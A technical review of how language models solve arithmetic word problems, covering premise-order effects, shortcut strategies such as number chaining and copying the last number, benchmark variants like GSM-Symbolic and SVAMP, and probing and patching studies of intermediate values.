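To speed up the rewriting, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that tried different orderings until a model gave a wrong answer. If that ordering preserved the correct answer, they could use it for the rewritten problem. R-GSM is therefore likely to contain more orderings that cause errors than a random sample would, and the drop in accuracy overstates the effect of a random reordering.

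A search like this can produce an apparent order effect where there is none. A five-sentence problem with a fixed last sentence has 23 alternative orderings. If a model fails on 5% of them for reasons unrelated to order, the chance that it fails on at least one of the 23 is 1 - 0.95<sup>23</sup>, or 69%. With six sentences there are 119 alternatives, and the search would almost always find a failure.

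The bias in R-GSM is much smaller than that, because many orderings change the answer and so couldn't be used in the rewriting. The models also solved most of the reordered problems. The bias is probably largest for whichever model the program tested, but Chen and colleagues don't name that model.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo write out logic proofs that used 12 if-then rules. It got 96.5% right when the rules were listed in the order the proof used them, but only 76.0% to 84.5% when they were listed in four other kinds of order. The researchers generated those orders without checking whether a model failed on them, so selection can't explain this drop.

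### Sampling orderings instead

A test of reordered word problems can avoid the selection effect by choosing the orderings before any model sees them.

1. Write sentences that keep their meaning when they move. *DIMSUM* (2025) points out that reordering can change whom a pronoun refers to, and with it the answer. Names should therefore replace pronouns, and events should have explicit times. Thomas's loss could become "On the way home from the bank, Thomas lost 10 of his $20 bills."

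2. List the orderings that preserve the answer and draw several at random, leaving out the original. Use the same ones for every model.

3. Measure how far each ordering is from the original. Chen and colleagues use Kendall's tau in their logic test. If C is the number of pairs of sentences that keep their relative order and D is the number that swap, then

   τ = (C - D) / (C + D)

The original order has a tau of 1 and the reverse order has a tau of -1. The shuffled order that Lin and colleagues use (third, first, second) keeps one pair in its original order and reverses two, so its tau is -1/3. Plotting accuracy against tau shows whether a model's accuracy drops with any departure from the original order or only with certain kinds.

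4. Include a reworded version in the original order. Reordering often requires new wording. In one R-GSM problem, "one item that cost $15.00" had to become "an item", with a separate sentence for the price. Without this control, a tester can't tell whether the order or the wording caused a change.

5. Report the average over orderings separately from the worst case. If a model solves every problem in 20 of its 24 orderings, its average is 83%, but a search for a failure would find one for every problem and give it a score of 0%.

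Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled orderings this way for a task without stories. Each problem lists rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = -2, along with irrelevant ones, and asks for G(F(3)). Tao applied the same 50 orderings, the original and 49 random ones, to each of 100 problems and gave all 16 models the same prompts.

Tao averages accuracy over all 50 orderings, so the study doesn't give the size of the order effect. The more accurate models distinguished the orderings more clearly in their internal states. This is unexpected, because a model that copes well with reordering might be expected to represent every version of a problem alike. The rank correlation was between 0.62 and 0.86, depending on the kind of problem. For the problems with three functions, it was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled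 for model size. The correlation doesn't show that keeping track of the order helps, but it suggests that a model can answer correctly without discarding the order.

### New numbers, longer problems and irrelevant details

Several well-known tests alter word problems without moving any sentences. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Other versions of the templates add one or two clauses, or a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Each question followed eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

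One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24. Adding a second clause, a 25% discount on bills above $10, changes it to $18.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

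| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Scores drop when the original questions are given new names and numbers, which could mean that models had seen the originals in training. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. But the drop is small for the stronger models, and researchers dispute its statistical basis. The score on the original questions comes from only 100 items, so a score of 87% has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats this score as exact. They acknowledge that their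 results would not be significant under the two-sample test that other researchers recommend.

GSM-Symbolic also treats the variation between its 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's scores on the sets have a standard deviation of about 3 points. A model with an independent 79% chance of solving each of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so occasional errors are enough to explain the variation. Still, the models evidently had not fully mastered the templates, since someone who had would get every version right.

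Changing the names and numbers in a problem can't reveal the use of number chaining or a running total, because if either method works on a template, it still works when the numbers change.

Adding clauses makes a problem longer and usually adds steps. Accuracy falls faster as Mirzadeh and colleagues add clauses, which they take as further evidence of pattern matching. But the faster decline could reflect harder steps, because the clauses aren't equally hard. In the phone example, the first added clause introduces another price band, while the second requires the solver to check a condition and calculate a percentage.

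The irrelevant clauses had the largest effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. This partly resembles number chaining, because the models used a number they should have ignored and took its sign from a nearby word. They still worked out Sunday's 88 correctly, so they were not chaining throughout.

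The mistake might also come from treating everything in a maths question as relevant, as it usually is at school. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models learned to do this from their training data. They gave the models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, but most models still did about as badly. Whatever the cause, this is an effect of distraction and is not evidence about order.

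### Proof shape and sentence order

Length and order are easier to separate when a program generates the problems. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) generates word problems from proof trees, diagrams that show which facts each result depends on. It can vary a tree's depth (how many steps build on one another), its width (how many separate facts go into it), its shape, and the order of the problem's sentences.

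In a linear problem, each step combines at most one earlier result with facts given in the text. The equations in the earlier sections all work like this. A nonlinear problem also has steps that combine two calculated results. For example, Ann has 5 apples and Ben has 3 more than Ann, while Dan has 9 and Eve has 4 fewer than Dan. How many do Ben and Eve have together? The solver has to keep Ben's 8 while working out Eve's 5, then add them to get 13. A single running total can't do this even when the sentences are in the most convenient order, so nonlinear problems would be a useful addition to a test for that shortcut.

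Accuracy fell as the proofs became deeper and wider, and it fell more on nonlinear problems. On one particularly hard set, OpenAI's o1 solved 5% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 11%. Both are reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. These scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from the order of the sentences.

Opedal and colleagues studied order by moving a single sentence to the front of the problem, which leaves the length, the numbers and the proof unchanged. They did not search for failures. The models were sensitive even to this small change. This result is better evidence of an order effect in word problems than the R-GSM scores, although it doesn't show what a complete reshuffle would do.

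A study could separate the effects of an extra step, an irrelevant clause, and random order by writing each problem in eight versions, covering every combination of these changes, including none. It would also show whether the effects reinforce each other, as in Chen and colleagues' logic problems, where irrelevant rules made the order matter more.

### Copying the last number in the working

Order can also matter within a model's written working. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) studied how small models get from that working to the final answer. (This is not the Liu who studied shallow methods for finite-state systems.) The main experiments used three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and GSM8K problems that each model had already solved. Liu placed altered working in the model's reply and had the model produce only the final answer.

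The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The exact set of problems differs slightly between rows.

| Working placed before the answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Wrong numbers throughout | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Wrong steps, correct final number | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct steps, final number removed | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |

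Qwen and Llama gave the right answer nearly every time when the correct number came last, even if every step before it was wrong. When the steps were correct and the last number was wrong, they copied the wrong number more than 90% of the time. Removing that number raised their accuracy, so they could sometimes finish the calculation but didn't when there was a number to copy. Gemma's scores are harder to interpret because it reached only about 60% even with fully correct working, apparently due to the test's format.

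The models' shortcut of copying the last number depends on both the number's position and whether it looks like an answer. Qwen copied a wrong number 77% of the time when it came after the words "should be", but only 21% of the time when it came after "Note:".

Liu also found that the models' final answers matched the last number in their own, unaltered working about 97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time even when the answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence for the shortcut, because a model that miscalculated, wrote down the result and then reported it would produce the same match. The experiments with altered working provide the stronger evidence, since they show that the earlier steps often have no influence when the model reports its answer.

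The shortcut also helps explain why shuffling written steps has a limited effect on accuracy. When Liu shuffled the steps but kept the one containing the answer at the end, Qwen recovered 99% of the accuracy lost to a full shuffle, and Llama recovered 93%. This is consistent with the R-GSM results. In the example about Thomas, the model made its mistake while writing the steps, then carried it into the answer by copying the last number.

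Larger models copied a wrong last number less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so in only about 10% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in at most about a third, although both still depended heavily on the correct answer appearing in the working. Liu calls these results preliminary because they come from two models. Size may not be the only factor, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 copied the wrong number 71% of the time, somewhat less often than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

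### Order effects in newer models

A search found no repeats of R-GSM on reasoning models from 2025 and 2026, though some may exist, so the size of the order effect in current models is uncertain. In GSM-Symbolic, adding relevant clauses no longer lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but adding an irrelevant clause still lowered it by 15 points. Sensitivity to order could likewise have disappeared or persisted in newer models.

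The effect of reordering may shrink in models that write long working, because they can restate the facts in a convenient order before calculating anything. This would help with unknown quantities, but it would help less with a problem like the one about Thomas, where the model first has to notice that the events aren't described in the order they happened.

Recent studies of other tasks still find order effects, but not always in the same direction. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from general statements that allow exceptions. On one type, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most models. A tester who looks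 only for harm from reordering could miss effects like these.

*Lost in Reordering* (2026) is closer to arithmetic. It tests newer models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on GSM8K questions in Hindi and Malayalam, with five random reorderings. But it reorders groups of words, so it measures sensitivity to sentence structure more than to the order of premises.

Developers may also be able to reduce or remove the effect of premise order through training. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) proposes training models on logically equivalent orderings of the same problem. But a model whose scores no longer depend on order after such training may only have learned to chain numbers, as Lin and colleagues' small model seemed to do after training on shuffled premises.

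## Counting the benchmark items a shortcut gets right

If number chaining solves half the problems in a benchmark, a model that can do nothing else will still score about 50%. One way to correct for this is to count the problems that each shortcut solves and then measure the model's accuracy on the others. Lin and colleagues describe how they generated their equations, so the count takes only a short calculation. It takes more work for word problems, where a shortcut has to pick its operations from the wording.

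### How the mix of problems sets the score

In Lin and colleagues' data, a quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable, so number chaining is guaranteed to be right on 0.75<sup>n-1</sup> of the problems with n steps. The table adds the problems that chaining gets right by accident and compares the total with the scores of the small model trained on shuffled premises. The chaining figures are calculated from the paper's numbers and do not appear in the paper itself.

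| Steps | Problems without a subtrahend step | Expected score from chaining | Trained model, forward order | Trained model, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 56% | 58% | 87% | 83% |
| 4 | 42% | 45% | 57% | 53% |
| 5 | 32% | 35% | 43% | 37% |
| 6 | 24% | 27% | 23% | 23% |

A program that only chained numbers would score 76% on two-step problems and 27% on six-step problems. It treats long and short problems the same way, but longer problems are more likely to contain a subtrahend step. A score that falls with length is therefore weak evidence that length itself causes the difficulty. The trained model scored well above chaining on short problems and about the same as chaining on five-step problems in random order. On six-step problems, which were longer than any in its training data, it did slightly worse than chaining would.

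The paper also gives the model's accuracy for each number of subtrahend steps, so its overall score can be rebuilt from the parts. For four-step problems in forward order, with zero, one, two and three subtrahend steps, the shares and accuracies give:

0.42 × 1.00 + 0.42 × 0.33 + 0.14 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.12 = 0.57

This equals the published score, though the sum is again calculated from the paper's numbers. The rebuilt five-step score is less close, at 0.39 against the published 0.43. Each accuracy figure is based on 100 problems, so the rebuilt score has a margin of error of about 4 points and the mismatch could be chance. However, the rebuilt scores for reverse and random order are also about 4 points too low.

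Nearly three-quarters of the model's correct answers on four-step problems come from those without a subtrahend step. Its accuracy on the other four-step problems is only 26%. If the test had contained equal numbers of problems with zero, one, two and three subtrahend steps, the model would have scored 38%. On a test with no subtrahend steps, it would have scored 100%, and nobody would have had reason to suspect a shortcut.

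### Running the shortcuts as programs

A tester can do something similar for a benchmark whose problems don't come from a known recipe.

1. Write each shortcut as a program before looking at the answers. A program for word problems might add every number, but subtract those near words such as "gave" or "lost" and multiply by those near "each". It is worth including a very crude program that always applies the benchmark's most common equation.

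2. Run every program on every item and record which answers match the key.

3. Subtract the accidental matches. If Tom has 2 bags with 2 apples in each, a program that adds the numbers gets the right answer, 4. With 3 bags of 5 apples it gets 8 instead of 15. Filling each problem with several new sets of numbers exposes such matches, because a shortcut that is right by design stays right. The GSM-Symbolic templates would suit this well.

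4. Report the model's accuracy on the items that no program solves, next to its overall score. This group should also leave out the accidental matches.

Where new numbers aren't available, a formula can correct the total. If c is the share of items a program gets right and q is the chance of an accidental match on the items where the shortcut doesn't work, then the share it gets right by design is

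s = (c - q) / (1 - q)

For three-step equations, c is 0.58 and q is 1/23, which reproduces the 56% in the table. For word problems, q is harder to estimate because answers tend to be small whole numbers, and some are much more common than others.

The count also depends on how many programs the tester tries. Two numbers and one basic operation can produce only six results: a + b, a - b, b - a, a × b, a ÷ b and b ÷ a. Six programs that each always compute a different one of these would together solve every one-step problem with two numbers. A tester should therefore report how many items each program solves, as well as how many at least one of them solves.

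The items the shortcut gets wrong also tend to be longer and harder, so a model may score low on them because they are difficult, not because it relies on the shortcut. Comparing items with the same number of steps reduces this problem. A model may also properly solve items that the shortcut gets right, so the count is an upper bound on the share of the benchmark that the shortcut could explain. Accuracy on the remaining items shows how much the model can do without the shortcut.

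### Word problems without their questions

Before large language models took over this task, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, made this kind of count by withholding information from the models. They used two benchmarks of elementary word problems, MAWPS (2,373 problems) and ASDiv-A (1,218). Their models were small networks that read a problem and wrote an equation, which a program then evaluated. The strongest was Graph2Tree. They trained each model on four-fifths of a benchmark, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every problem had been tested.

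In one experiment, they trained the models on complete problems but deleted the question from each test problem. A model might see only that Jack had 8 pens, Mary had 5, and Jack gave 3 to Mary. In another, they built a model that had no information about word order. It processed each word separately and started its equation from the average of the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

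| Model | MAWPS | MAWPS, no question | ASDiv-A | ASDiv-A, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 86.7 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 58.7 |
| GTS | 88.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 60.7 |
| Graph2Tree | 88.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 64.4 |
| Model without word order | 77.9 | | 51.2 | |
| Most common equation every time | 17.7 | | 21.2 | |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns in the story and that the benchmarks overstate the models' ability. The evidence about the benchmarks is strong. A model with no access to word order, which usually based its equation on a single word, came within 11 points of the best model on MAWPS. In a problem where John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, it put all its attention on the word "every" and correctly wrote 3 × 8. When the problem instead gave the total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, it still focused on "every"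 and wrote 3 × 24.

In their one-step examples, the model's equations also use the numbers in the order they appear. If Joey had 9 pens and used 4, the model wrote 9 - 4. If Joey used 4 pens and had 9 initially, it wrote 4 - 9, giving -5 pens.

It is less clear what the missing questions show about the models. Most people who read about Jack's pens would expect to be asked how many he has left. A model that answers the usual question when none is given may still use the question when there is one.

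Patel and colleagues split the problems by whether a model had solved them without the question. When given the complete ASDiv-A problems, Graph2Tree solved 92.8% of the ones it had already solved without the question and 63.3% of the others. The first group made up nearly three-quarters of its correct answers, so it could have found most of them from the story alone.

But the 63.3% is also evidence against the model ignoring questions. A model that ignored them would write the same equation with and without them, so it would solve none of the harder group. Seq2Seq did almost equally well on both groups in MAWPS (86.8% and 86.7%). Splitting the problems by the model's own results shows that the question often made a difference, even though a model could frequently solve the benchmark's problems without it.

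### Changing the problems so that the shortcuts fail

Patel and colleagues then wrote a new test, SVAMP (Simple Variations on Arithmetic Math word Problems). They chose 100 one-operation problems to represent the different types in ASDiv-A and changed them by hand, sometimes in several ways at once, to make 1,000 problems that need at most two operations. They didn't select the problems by whether a model failed on them, so SVAMP avoids the selection effect in the R-GSM pairs.

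The changes affect the question, the events, or features that leave the answer the same, such as the order of the phrases.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Jack had 8 pens and Mary had 5. Jack gave 3 to Mary. How many does Jack have now? | 8 - 3 = 5 |
| Another question | Jack had 8 pens and Mary had 5. Jack gave 3 to Mary. How many does Mary have now? | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Another event | Jack had 8 pens and Mary had 5. Mary gave 3 to Jack. How many does Jack have now? | 8 + 3 = 11 |
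| Another order | Jack gave 3 pens to Mary. If Jack had 8 and Mary had 5 initially, how many does Jack have now? | 8 - 3 = 5 |

These problems are diagnostic in the same sense as the equations. A program that subtracts the last number from the first solves the original problem but fails all three variations.

Graph2Tree, trained on MAWPS and ASDiv-A together, solved 43.8% of SVAMP. The best model without word order reached 18.3%, not far above the 11.7% for always using the most common equation. Without the questions, Graph2Tree's score fell to 30.8%. Adding SVAMP problems to the training data raised the best score to about 65%, still well below the scores on the older benchmarks.

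Patel and colleagues also recalculated Graph2Tree's score after removing each kind of variation in turn. Removing the 462 problems with a changed question raised the score by 13.7 points, which implies that the model solved about 28% of those problems and 57% of the rest. This is better evidence that the model neglected questions than the deletion experiment, because these problems included a question and the answer depended on it.

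By the same calculation, Graph2Tree solved about 62% of the problems with reordered phrases but only about 25% of those with reordered objects, such as "3 stones and 8 marbles" in place of "8 marbles and 3 stones". Many problems combine several changes, so neither figure isolates the effect of order.

SVAMP is also harder partly because fewer of its problems contain only two numbers. Graph2Tree solved 93.3% of the two-number problems in ASDiv-A and 59.0% of the three-number problems. On SVAMP, it solved 78.3% and 25.4%. Combined with its overall scores of 82% on ASDiv-A and 44% on SVAMP, these figures imply that two-number problems make up roughly 70% of ASDiv-A but only about 35% of SVAMP. If SVAMP had the same share of two-number problems as ASDiv-A, Graph2Tree would have scored about 62% on it. About half of the drop from 82% to 44% therefore comes from SVAMP's larger share of problems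 with three or four numbers.

That doesn't make the drop an artefact, because the extra numbers are part of the test. The two benchmarks need almost the same number of operations on average (1.23 and 1.24), so most of the additional numbers in SVAMP don't affect the answer. A shortcut that uses every number will fail on problems that contain these irrelevant ones.

### Direct answers on newer benchmarks

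The counts by Patel and colleagues cover MAWPS, ASDiv-A and SVAMP and predate GSM8K, so they can't be used to estimate how many GSM8K problems a shortcut would solve. None of the studies discussed here provides an item-by-item count for GSM8K. Its problems take between two and eight steps, and some have a structure that simple chaining can't handle. In one, red chickens lay 3 eggs a day and white ones lay 5, there are 2 more white chickens than red, and together they lay 42 eggs a day. The number of red chickens is (42 - 2 × 5) / (3 + 5) = 4. The programs described above could measure how common such problems are compared with those a shortcut can solve.

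Recent scores suggest that it would be worth counting the items a shortcut gets right. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) compares methods for reasoning without written steps, and includes ordinary models trained to answer directly. All the models learned from an enlarged version of GSM8K's training data with 385,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct direct answers and, in brackets, the score of the same model when trained to write its steps.

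| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3 (59.7) | 38.5 (61.6) | 57.8 (98.3) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0 (62.5) | 38.1 (66.5) | 67.8 (97.8) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.2 (72.4) | 56.7 (73.4) | 96.7 (98.3) |

The largest model hardly needed written steps on MultiArith, another set of elementary word problems, but it got only 56.7% of SVAMP right. Testing it on MultiArith alone would make its direct answers look much better. Ouali and colleagues attribute their own method's weaker results on SVAMP to distractor numbers, which appear in nearly half of SVAMP's questions but are rare in the training data. The same explanation may apply here. A model that has learned to use every number would struggle with distractors, but a model without that rule could struggle with them too.

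### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

A model can plan a solution correctly and still get the final answer wrong because of an arithmetic mistake. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, argue that such mistakes are the main reason models do badly on GSM8K when they answer directly. If they are right, low scores don't reliably show whether a model uses a shortcut.

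They tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on four versions of each problem. One is the ordinary problem, and the other three separate finding the right expression from calculating its value.

| Version | What the model receives | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 |
| Calculation only | What is the value of 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
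| Set-up with numbers | The ordinary problem, with a request for an expression | 12 × (50/60) |
| Set-up with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and works for y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) |

On GSM8K, the models made fewer errors in both set-up versions than in the calculation. Llama-3 8B found the right expression with letters for 45.7% of problems, and Qwen2.5-32B for 76.8%. Writing out steps helped mainly with the calculation, and the table shows how many percentage points it added.

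| Model | Ordinary | Calculation only | Set-up with numbers | Set-up with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 60.5 | 21.6 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.4 | 51.2 | 21.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.7 | 58.2 | 11.6 | 1.3 |

These gains also imply upper limits on the direct scores, since no score can exceed 100%. Without steps, Llama-3 8B can have calculated at most 35.2% of the expressions correctly, and Qwen2.5-32B at most 41.8%. Both limits are well below the models' scores for setting the problems up with letters.

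The result does not hold on SVAMP, although the paper's summary names both benchmarks. On SVAMP, models of all sizes did well at the calculation, often better than at the set-up. Cheng and colleagues explain that working out 5 - 3 is easier than recognising that the problem requires it, whereas the multi-step expressions in GSM8K are hard to evaluate all at once. The skill that limits a model therefore depends on the benchmark, and on SVAMP it is often the set-up, which is also where the older models' shortcuts failed.

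Even on GSM8K the comparison is somewhat uneven. An expression such as 12 × (50/60) takes many tokens to write, and the model can use each part when it produces the next, but it has to produce a numerical answer almost at once. The set-up score therefore shows how well a model can write out an expression. It does not show that the model has the whole expression ready when it answers with a number.

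The grading may also make the models' scores slightly too high. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the expressions with letters were correct, and it agreed with the researchers on 94% of 120 samples. In both of the disagreements the researchers show, it accepted a wrong expression.

More importantly, a shortcut can produce a correct expression. Patel and colleagues' models also wrote expressions, and one of them got more than three-quarters of MAWPS right without access to word order. Number chaining gives 6 + 2 - 3 + 4 for a = 6 + 2, b = a - 3, c = 4 + b, which is a correct expression for c. Cheng and colleagues' test shows where the errors arise, but it would need problems on which a shortcut gives the wrong expression to show how a model found the right one.

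Llama-3 8B's set-up score fell only from 45.7% to 42.8% when they reversed the order of the letters, and to 41.0% with random letters, so the model wasn't relying only on x coming before y. But the sentences stayed in the same order, so a method that follows the order of the text would still work.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors, more than failures of reasoning, may also explain why scores fall on altered versions of familiar problems. This is plausible when models answer without writing out their steps. It is less convincing for GSM-Symbolic, where models did write them out, because doing so made calculation much less difficult in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

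On harder problems, setting up the problem seems to be the bigger obstacle. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) tested 61 models on competition problems rewritten as realistic scenarios, without making the reasoning more complex. Scores fell by 13 points on average, and most errors came from setting up the wrong problem. Models also set up a smaller share of problems correctly when the original problems were harder.

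Separating the skills in the same way would be useful for the equations that GPT-4o and Claude did so poorly on. For example, in a = 6 + 2, b = 13 - a, c = 14 - b, the answer is 9. The same problem can be written as the single expression 14 - (13 - (6 + 2)), which has no names to follow and no premises to put in order. If a model solved the expression but failed on the equations, its difficulty would be in linking the equations. If it failed on both equally often, difficulty with the calculation would be enough to explain its errors. The wrong answers would still be worth checking, because a model that ignored the brackets would calculate 14 - 13 - 6 + 2 and answer -3.

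## Checking the model for intermediate values

Checking a model for intermediate values is not enough by itself to tell step-by-step solving from number chaining. Step-by-step solving has to produce each value before the next, while number chaining reaches an answer without any. But a model can lack intermediate values and still solve every problem correctly, by the parallel method that counts sign reversals. It can also hold an intermediate value that it doesn't use to reach its answer.

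### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a value from a model's hidden state at one layer and one token. The researcher runs the model on many problems, saves that hidden state each time, and labels it with the true intermediate value. The most common kind, a linear probe, gives every possible value v a score:

score(v) = w<sub>v</sub> · h + c<sub>v</sub>

Here h is the hidden state, w<sub>v</sub> is a list of weights and c<sub>v</sub> is a constant. The probe's reading is the value with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the readings match the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new problems and compares its accuracy with that of guessing.

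In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for every variable, layer and token on 10,000 problems and tested the probes on 2,000 others. To stop the probes from memorising sums, they made sure that no expression in the training problems, such as 2 + 3, appeared in the test problems. They counted a value as computed only where a probe was more than 90% accurate.

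### Yu's probes

Yu used 2,000 problems, 1,600 to train the probes and 400 to test them. The values were whole numbers from 0 to 19, all equally common, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. Yu applied the probes at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

When Qwen2.5-72B was prompted to answer directly, the probes could detect the first value (given in the problem) and the last (the answer) in its later layers. They could hardly detect the middle values when there was more than one, and they did worse on longer problems. Detection of the final answer rose sharply in the last layers, even when the values before it had not become detectable. Yu suspects that the model guesses the answer from experience.

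In the Mistral model trained to internalise its steps, by contrast, the values became readable one after another. The readability of each value started to rise once that of the previous one had levelled off. For the second value, it rose at about layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and at about layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, no layers remained for the fourth and fifth values. When the equations were reversed, the probes could read only the given value, not even the final answer.

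These probe readings are consistent with Mistral's accuracy, which was far lower on five-step and reversed problems, so the probes probably detected something related to solving the problems.

The Qwen results are harder to interpret. Number chaining predicts a missing middle value, but it can't easily explain why reversing the equations hurt Qwen so much. Yu also probed only one token. In the small GPT-2 model trained on forward-order problems, patching located each result at the end of its own equation. A model that works this way could compute the middle values where their equations end and carry only the answer to the last token.

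### Values that a probe misses

A probe can also miss a value that is present at the token it reads. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, demonstrates this with a digit that the model merely copies from the question. In each set of ten word problems, only the last digit of one number differed, so any difference between the model's hidden states at the last prompt token must come from that digit.

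Shalev Merin took sets of ten versions of a problem, subtracted each set's average hidden state to remove everything the versions share, and trained a probe on the remainder. The probe's average accuracy was at least 79% in all four models tested, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary probe, which uses one problem at a time, was 12% to 27% accurate, and at most 52% accurate after training on 45,000 questions.

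The ordinary probe performs poorly because changing one digit alters the hidden state only slightly, while changing the question alters it much more along the same directions. The comparison favors the successful probe, which had access to all ten versions of each test question. But its success still shows that the digit was in the hidden state, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent.

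Shalev Merin lists Yu's study among those open to this objection, but the objection probably applies less to Yu's problems than to word problems. When prompts differed only in their numbers, as in "What is 247 plus 580?", ordinary probes recovered both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy. Yu's problems are also nearly identical apart from their numbers, and the probes easily recovered the given value. So the middle values may really have been missing from Qwen's last token, although a computed value could be harder to recover than a copied one.

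### Values that a model does not use

A successful probe can be misleading too, because it may be picking up the numbers in the question rather than an intermediate value the model computed. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about park benches to some problems and varied the benches' colour. With the set average removed, a probe at the last prompt token identified the colour at least 99% of the time in the model tested. If a probe can recover an irrelevant colour there, it will also be able to recover the numbers a problem needs.

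A linear probe can then do the arithmetic itself. Suppose that a hidden state stores two numbers, p and q, as amounts along two different directions, without adding them. The probe can learn this score:

score(v) = v(p + q) - v²/2

A probe can score each candidate value v as v(p + q) − v²/2, which is highest when v equals p + q. If p is 3 and q is 5, the score is 31.5 for 7, 32 for 8 and 31.5 for 9, so the probe outputs 8 even if the model never calculated it. Testing the probe on expressions that weren't in its training data, as Kudo and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this, because the same rule works for new sums. Earlier work cited by Shalev Merin suggests that models store the sizes of numbers partly in a form that this rule can use.

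A probe may also recover the intermediate value from the answer. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, which leaves 47. If a model held 47 and a copy of 13, a probe could add them to get the intermediate value, 60. Shalev Merin ran into this ambiguity with Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers several times. Just before the answer's last digit, probes could read the intermediate value better than copies of the question's numbers could explain. But no probe could distinguish the intermediate value from the answer with the last number added back.

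Even a value the model has computed may have no effect at the token where a probe finds it. In a test of factual recall, Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B the name of a city and asked for the capital of the country it is in. At the prompt's last token, a probe could read the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on. Yet replacing the whole hidden state there with one from a prompt about another country left the answer unchanged through layer 20. A probe could also read the country at the city's name, and making the same replacement there, in layers 4 to 12, produced the other country's capital 82% to 84% of the time.

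Kudo and colleagues included a variable that the question didn't need in some of their arithmetic problems. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write its working, the probes read the needed intermediate value with at best 47.7% accuracy and the unneeded one with at best 43.7%. Here too, a partly readable value at that stage is weak evidence that the model will use it.

### Patching direct answers

Patching can test whether a model uses an intermediate value. Shalev Merin applied it to Qwen2.5-7B's direct answers on the kind of two-step problem that Kudo and colleagues had studied, in which the equations come in reverse order and all the values are single digits. In Kudo and colleagues' test of direct answers, the model solved 77.8% of such problems. Their probes decoded the intermediate value before the answer with up to 69.1% accuracy, well above chance but below their 90% threshold.

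The patching used pairs of problems with the same answer but different intermediate values, such as these:

| | Premises | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Partner | a = 3 + b, b = 2 + 1 | 3 | 6 |

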